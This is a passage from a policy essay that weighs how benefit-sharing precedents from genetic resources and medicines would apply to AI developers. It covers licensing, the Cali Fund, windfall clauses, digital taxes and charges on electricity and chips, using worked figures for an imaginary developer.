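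The third study, of an American monopoly in peacetime, is the closest precedent for proposals to impose licences on AI developers. In 1956 the telephone company Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and counted how often later inventors cited each group. Citations of Bell's patents by other companies rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. The whole gain came from outside telecommunications, because Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment and a rival with a free licence had nobody to sell to.

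### Surprise and expectation

These three studies are good evidence that a licence helps other people build on an invention, but much weaker evidence about what companies would do if they expected licences. The German chemists had made their inventions before the war, so the licences could not have discouraged that work. German companies could also learn little about peacetime from a seizure during a world war, and they kept their home market throughout.

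Comparing licensed fields with unlicensed ones could hide a loss of confidence that affected both. Suppose German companies trusted foreign patents less after the war and did less research in every field. Patents might fall from 100 a year to 90 in the unlicensed fields, while competition raised them from 100 to 117 in the licensed fields. The comparison would show a gain of 30 percent (117/90), although total patenting had risen only 3.5 percent, from 200 to 207. If the general decline had been larger, total patenting would have fallen, and the comparison could still have shown a gain.

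Bell was also unusual in being a regulated monopoly whose telephone customers paid for its laboratories, so it did not depend on royalties to fund research. The settlement barred it from most other businesses, which may have encouraged small companies to enter fields where they would otherwise have had to compete with it. A drug company or a start-up that relies on income from one product might react quite differently to compulsory licensing.

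Canada's old system is the closest example of compulsory licensing that companies could expect. From 1969 the country routinely licensed imports of patented drugs, usually for a royalty of 4 percent. The world's drug industry kept growing, but Canada made up only about 2 percent of its sales, too little for the licences to affect decisions about research. American manufacturers still opposed the system. Weber and Mills cite the legal scholar Heinz Klug, who argues that the manufacturers cared less about Canada's market than about the example it set for developing countries. Canada ended the system in 1993, while governments were negotiating the rules that became TRIPS.

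## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An imaginary developer with $100 billion in annual revenue and $20 billion in profit helps show how far the record on genes and medicines applies to AI. All its figures are illustrative. Its revenue is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in August 2026, and its 20 percent profit margin is about twice the adjusted margin Anthropic reported.

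### What the developer would owe

At the Cali Fund's suggested rates, the developer would owe $200 million based on its profit or $100 million based on its revenue, and it would presumably pay the smaller sum. It would owe nothing under the windfall clause, which applies only once profit reaches 0.1 percent of world product. That threshold is about $126 billion, based on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projection of $126.3 trillion in world output for 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profit at about 0.06 percent of world product, about four times the imaginary developer's share.

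| Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $737 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $100 million | $0 |

The last row describes a company that spends nearly all its income on research and computing power. It could cut its Cali payment to $20 million by choosing the rate on profit. If it had to pay on revenue, it would pay 5 percent of its profit, while the company with ten times the profit would pay half a percent. A charge on revenue is harder to avoid, but it takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable companies.

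*The Intelligence Dividend*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a version of the windfall clause that starts when a company's profits reach 0.25 percent of gross world product, or about $275 billion. Even the trillion-dollar company would earn too little to trigger it.

The real Cali Fund might get much less than $100 million from the developer, because it covers only companies that use genetic sequence data. If 3 percent of the developer's revenue came from tools for biologists, the developer would pay only $3 million under the product-based rule that the COP17 Presidency raised with ministers in Yerevan.

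A payment of $100 million would be about 16 times what all countries together receive in a year from contracts under the Nagoya Protocol. The larger sum favours a scheme for AI, because transaction costs would take a much smaller share. If the scheme cost $10 million a year to run, nine-tenths of this one payment would be left. But the AI developer would have more reason to fight the payment than a flu-vaccine maker that owes $1 million. The money would also come to only 5 cents for each of the two billion people without internet access.

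### What countries without AI companies control

Countries rich in plants and microbes controlled the physical samples, but they lost much of that control once researchers put the genetic sequences online. Countries without frontier AI developers have similarly limited control over text. According to Dennis and colleagues, some of the largest known training datasets hold more than 15 trillion tokens, equal to about 128 million books. If a country could withdraw a million books' worth of text, the developer would lose less than 1 percent of such a dataset, and it could replace some of the loss with text that its own models generate. The comparison holds on this point, and it is an argument against separate payments to data suppliers.

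Minerals give a few countries more power. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to pause production. But China has frontier developers of its own. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, mines most of the world's cobalt, and it suspended exports in February 2025. The price rose sharply, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so the rise would hardly have affected AI developers. Countries with cheap electricity can attract data centres, but a developer can choose among many such places, as a drug company can choose among plant species.

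The comparison with genetic resources is too pessimistic about the bargaining power a country gets from its own customers, because a developer cannot replace them with customers elsewhere. If Brazil barred a developer, the developer would lose its Brazilian subscribers and could not make up for them by selling more in Mexico, where it is already selling as much as it can. Customers also pay every month, so a government could withdraw access at any time. Flu manufacturers pay the World Health Organization partly because they need its network every year, and access to customers could work the same way for AI.

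Small countries have less of this power, mainly because of transaction costs. Suppose the developer sells $50 million a year in one country and earns a profit of $10 million there. A charge of 1 percent of sales would cost it $500,000, and if the paperwork cost another $2 million, it would stay. In a country where it sold only $5 million and earned $1 million, it would leave, because the paperwork would cost more than its profit. But if fifty countries of that size used one form and one collecting office, the charges and paperwork would total $4.5 million against a combined profit of $50 million.

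A government can also offer to sign a safety agreement. Its signature can become more valuable as others sign, whereas a drug company that can already test many species will pay little for one more. If ten countries could each host a dangerous training run and nine have agreed to forbid it, the tenth signature is worth more than any of the others because it removes the last place where the run could happen. Other countries would have little reason to pay for the signature of a country without the electricity and chips to host such a run.

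Dennis and colleagues draw a warning from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty made the world safer but also created a lasting inequality between those countries and the nuclear powers, which has become more contentious over time.

### A few payers with powerful governments

The Cali Fund needs money from thousands of companies, while a few frontier developers could supply most of what an AI fund needs. A small office could bill them, and each developer could see whether its competitors had paid. A large drug company can say that it shouldn't be the first of thousands to pay, but that excuse would be weaker for one of five AI developers.

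The drug industry also has an objection that would be weaker for AI. Its international association said, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, that the Cali Fund relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. A drug company may have made a product without using any sequence data, but a developer of general models can hardly deny that it trained on public text. A similar objection would arise for a company like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. It would want to count only its AI sales, and would have to agree with the fund on how much AI contributes to the advertising revenue from a search page.

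Having few payers also makes a fund fragile. If five developers each owed $100 million and one refused, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and the other four's payments would give their rival an advantage. Government support matters even more, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a scheme that either country opposed would lose a large part of its base. The United States is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity or the High Seas Treaty.

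China would owe nothing under a rule like the High Seas Treaty's, which charges only developed countries, because it counts as a developing country in UN environmental talks. At the Yerevan conference, some large economies wanted emerging economies to help pay for nature protection. Carbon Brief reports that countries agreed only that a government wanting to join the list of donors can "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference. An AI fund that copied the old list of rich countries would charge Portugal but not China, which has the second-largest group of frontier developers.

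### What a patent pool or compulsory licence could obtain

A patent pool could ask an AI developer to license its patents free of charge in poorer countries. The developer might well agree, since it would give up little, but the patents would not help people there much. Many of the methods behind language models are in published papers that anyone can use, and companies keep the most valuable recent ones secret. The pool would be more useful if the developer also contributed the weights of older models, documentation or computing credits, but the developer would have to do this voluntarily.

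A compulsory licence would obtain even less. A government could authorise a local company to use a training method that the developer had patented there, but Article 31 of TRIPS covers only patents. The separate article that protects trade secrets has no procedure for licensing them without the owner's consent. A government that ignored these limits would still have nothing to copy, because the weights are files on servers in another country. The licence would also raise no money from the developer, because the local company would owe the developer a royalty.

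The mRNA vaccine hub in South Africa lacked the owner's process but could start from a published sequence. An AI team without the weights would have to train its own model, which requires data, computing power and skilled staff. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing any one of these does little good without the others. Skilled staff may be the hardest to share, since top researchers can earn more than $1 million a year at the leading companies and compulsory licences don't apply to people.

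The developer's home government could compel more sharing than foreign governments could. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors as a remedy for its illegal monopoly. A court could in principle order an AI developer to share its model weights in the same way. But such orders are meant to restore competition in the home market, so foreign companies might not benefit.

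Sharing by consent works better for AI than for medicines. When Apotex made HIV drugs for Rwanda, it needed a factory, a regulator's approval and shipping. If an AI developer published its model's weights, anyone with a good internet connection could download them within hours, and each extra copy would cost almost nothing. People would still need computers to run the model, but they wouldn't have to learn how to manufacture it.

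Security concerns also limit the sharing of model weights. Supplying a generic HIV drug in Malawi endangers nobody in the United States, but a published model might help someone in Malawi or anywhere else carry out a cyberattack. The developer's government might therefore forbid it to share the weights, even if a pool or treaty called for it. Sharing money, or supervised access to a model on the developer's own servers, poses much less of a security risk.

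### Faster than a licensing procedure

A provider of genetic resources may wait decades for a royalty, because no one earns anything until a plant has become a drug. AI developers earn revenue every month, so a fund could start collecting in its first year. This makes AI much better suited to yearly payments than seeds or medicines.

Compulsory licences are less useful for AI, however, because the technology changes so quickly. Canada needed 25 months to get from the approval of Apotex's drug to its first shipment. In slightly less time, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell by more than 99 percent. If a government spent two years trying to license a particular model, an equally good one might be nearly free by the end. The newest models might still be worth licensing, but newer ones would be available by the time the procedure ended.

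The windfall clause has a different timing problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* mainly criticises it for taking effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The imaginary developer could earn $20 billion a year for decades without owing anything. A small yearly payment would start earlier and give everyone practice in sharing gains, although it would do little about the concentration itself.

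The gains from AI may already be widening gaps between countries. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports the IMF's concern that the AI boom and high energy costs are increasing economic divides. The 95 percent figure is weak evidence about AI, though, because the largest economies account for most of the world's growth in any year.

### Charging where developers sell

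Love argues for enforcing pandemic benefit sharing when manufacturers get approval for their products and sell them, instead of tracing who used which virus sequence. The same argument applies to AI, where tracing a supplier's text through a model is even harder. Any government whose country has enough customers could require AI companies to pay as a condition of selling their services there. If a third of the developer's revenue came from abroad, a 1 percent charge on those sales would raise about $330 million a year.

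The European Union could use this power best, because a developer would not want to lose 450 million potential customers. But an EU-wide tax on digital companies needs the agreement of all 27 member states, and a few of them earn a lot from hosting American technology companies. France introduced its own tax in 2019. The American government responded by announcing 25 percent tariffs on $1.3 billion worth of French goods, though it suspended them before they took effect. Such a threat would be harder for smaller countries to ignore, as Kenya and even Canada have found with their digital taxes.

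Companies can retaliate too. Apple and Meta have both delayed AI products in the European Union because of its regulations. A delay harms customers less if they can use a good open-weight model instead, so open models make a government's threat to exclude a developer more credible. But they also reduce the sales on which the government could charge the developer a fee.

Governments may have more reason to try this with AI than they had with genes. A country loses no tax revenue when a foreign company reads a bacterium's sequence, but it may lose some when AI replaces workers. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* compares taxes on labour, which average 34.9 percent of labour costs in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, with an average corporate tax rate of 20.2 percent. At those rates, if a company that spends $1 million on staff replaced them with a $400,000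 foreign AI service and kept the rest as profit, the government's revenue would fall from $349,000 to about $121,000. The developer would pay tax on its own profit elsewhere.

The stalled Pillar One plan is one way to divide such profits. The OECD argued in an earlier report that the right to tax them could no longer depend only on a company's physical presence. Under the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, the countries where customers live would tax a quarter of a very large company's profit above 10 percent of its revenue. These countries would tax $2.5 billion of the imaginary developer's profit.

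A country that accounted for $50 million of the developer's sales could tax 0.05 percent of the reallocated profit, or $1.25 million. At a rate of 20 percent it would collect $250,000, while a 3 percent digital services tax on the same sales would raise $1.5 million. The convention would require countries to drop existing digital services taxes, and a country that imposed a new one would lose its share of the reallocated profit. This country would give up $1.25 million in revenue by joining, so the exchange would be a bad one unless the convention also protected it from tariffs that would cost it more than that.

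### Charging for electricity and chips

*The Intelligence Dividend* proposes charging data centres a few dollars for each megawatt-hour of electricity, at sites with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. The fee would apply to open and closed models alike, and a company could not avoid it by moving its accounts. Its example is a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where nearly all the companies involved changed within two years but electricity use did not. If the developer's models used 4 gigawatts all year, a $3 fee would come to about $105 million, close to the developer's bill at the Cali Fund's revenue rate.

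Only the countries that host the data centres could collect this fee. Most of the money would therefore go to the American government, which could choose whether to pass it on. If another host country charged a fee on its own, operators might build their next data centre elsewhere. The American government could also make it harder for that country to import American chips.

Chips are easier to control because few companies make them. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Either government could in theory make exports depend on payments to a common fund. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so neither government is likely to do this if the United States objects.

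The United States has used its control over chips to raise money for itself. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. China's government then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. This suggests that a powerful country can collect money from chip sales, and that the buyer's government may retaliate by turning to domestic suppliers.

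### Taxing developers at home

The developer's home government could collect most simply, because it already taxes the company. If the developer were American, the federal rate of 21 percent on its $20 billion of profit would bring in $4.2 billion before deductions and credits. Sending a twentieth of this to other countries would provide $210 million a year, about twice the Cali payment, and the developer would owe nothing extra. Foreign governments would have no reason to retaliate.

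The obstacle is domestic politics, since the money would otherwise pay for services for voters. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. If the government raised the tax rate to pay for the transfer, the developer could move profits to a subsidiary in a lower-tax country. It could also lobby against the increase by arguing that higher taxes would help China.

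A minimum tax that every country applied would make it harder to move profits. Governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent in 2021, but in June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts. Congress then dropped a proposed retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. Other governments therefore have little power to collect taxes that the United States chooses not to collect. China could tax its own developers in the same way, but those that give away their best models probably have much less profit to tax.
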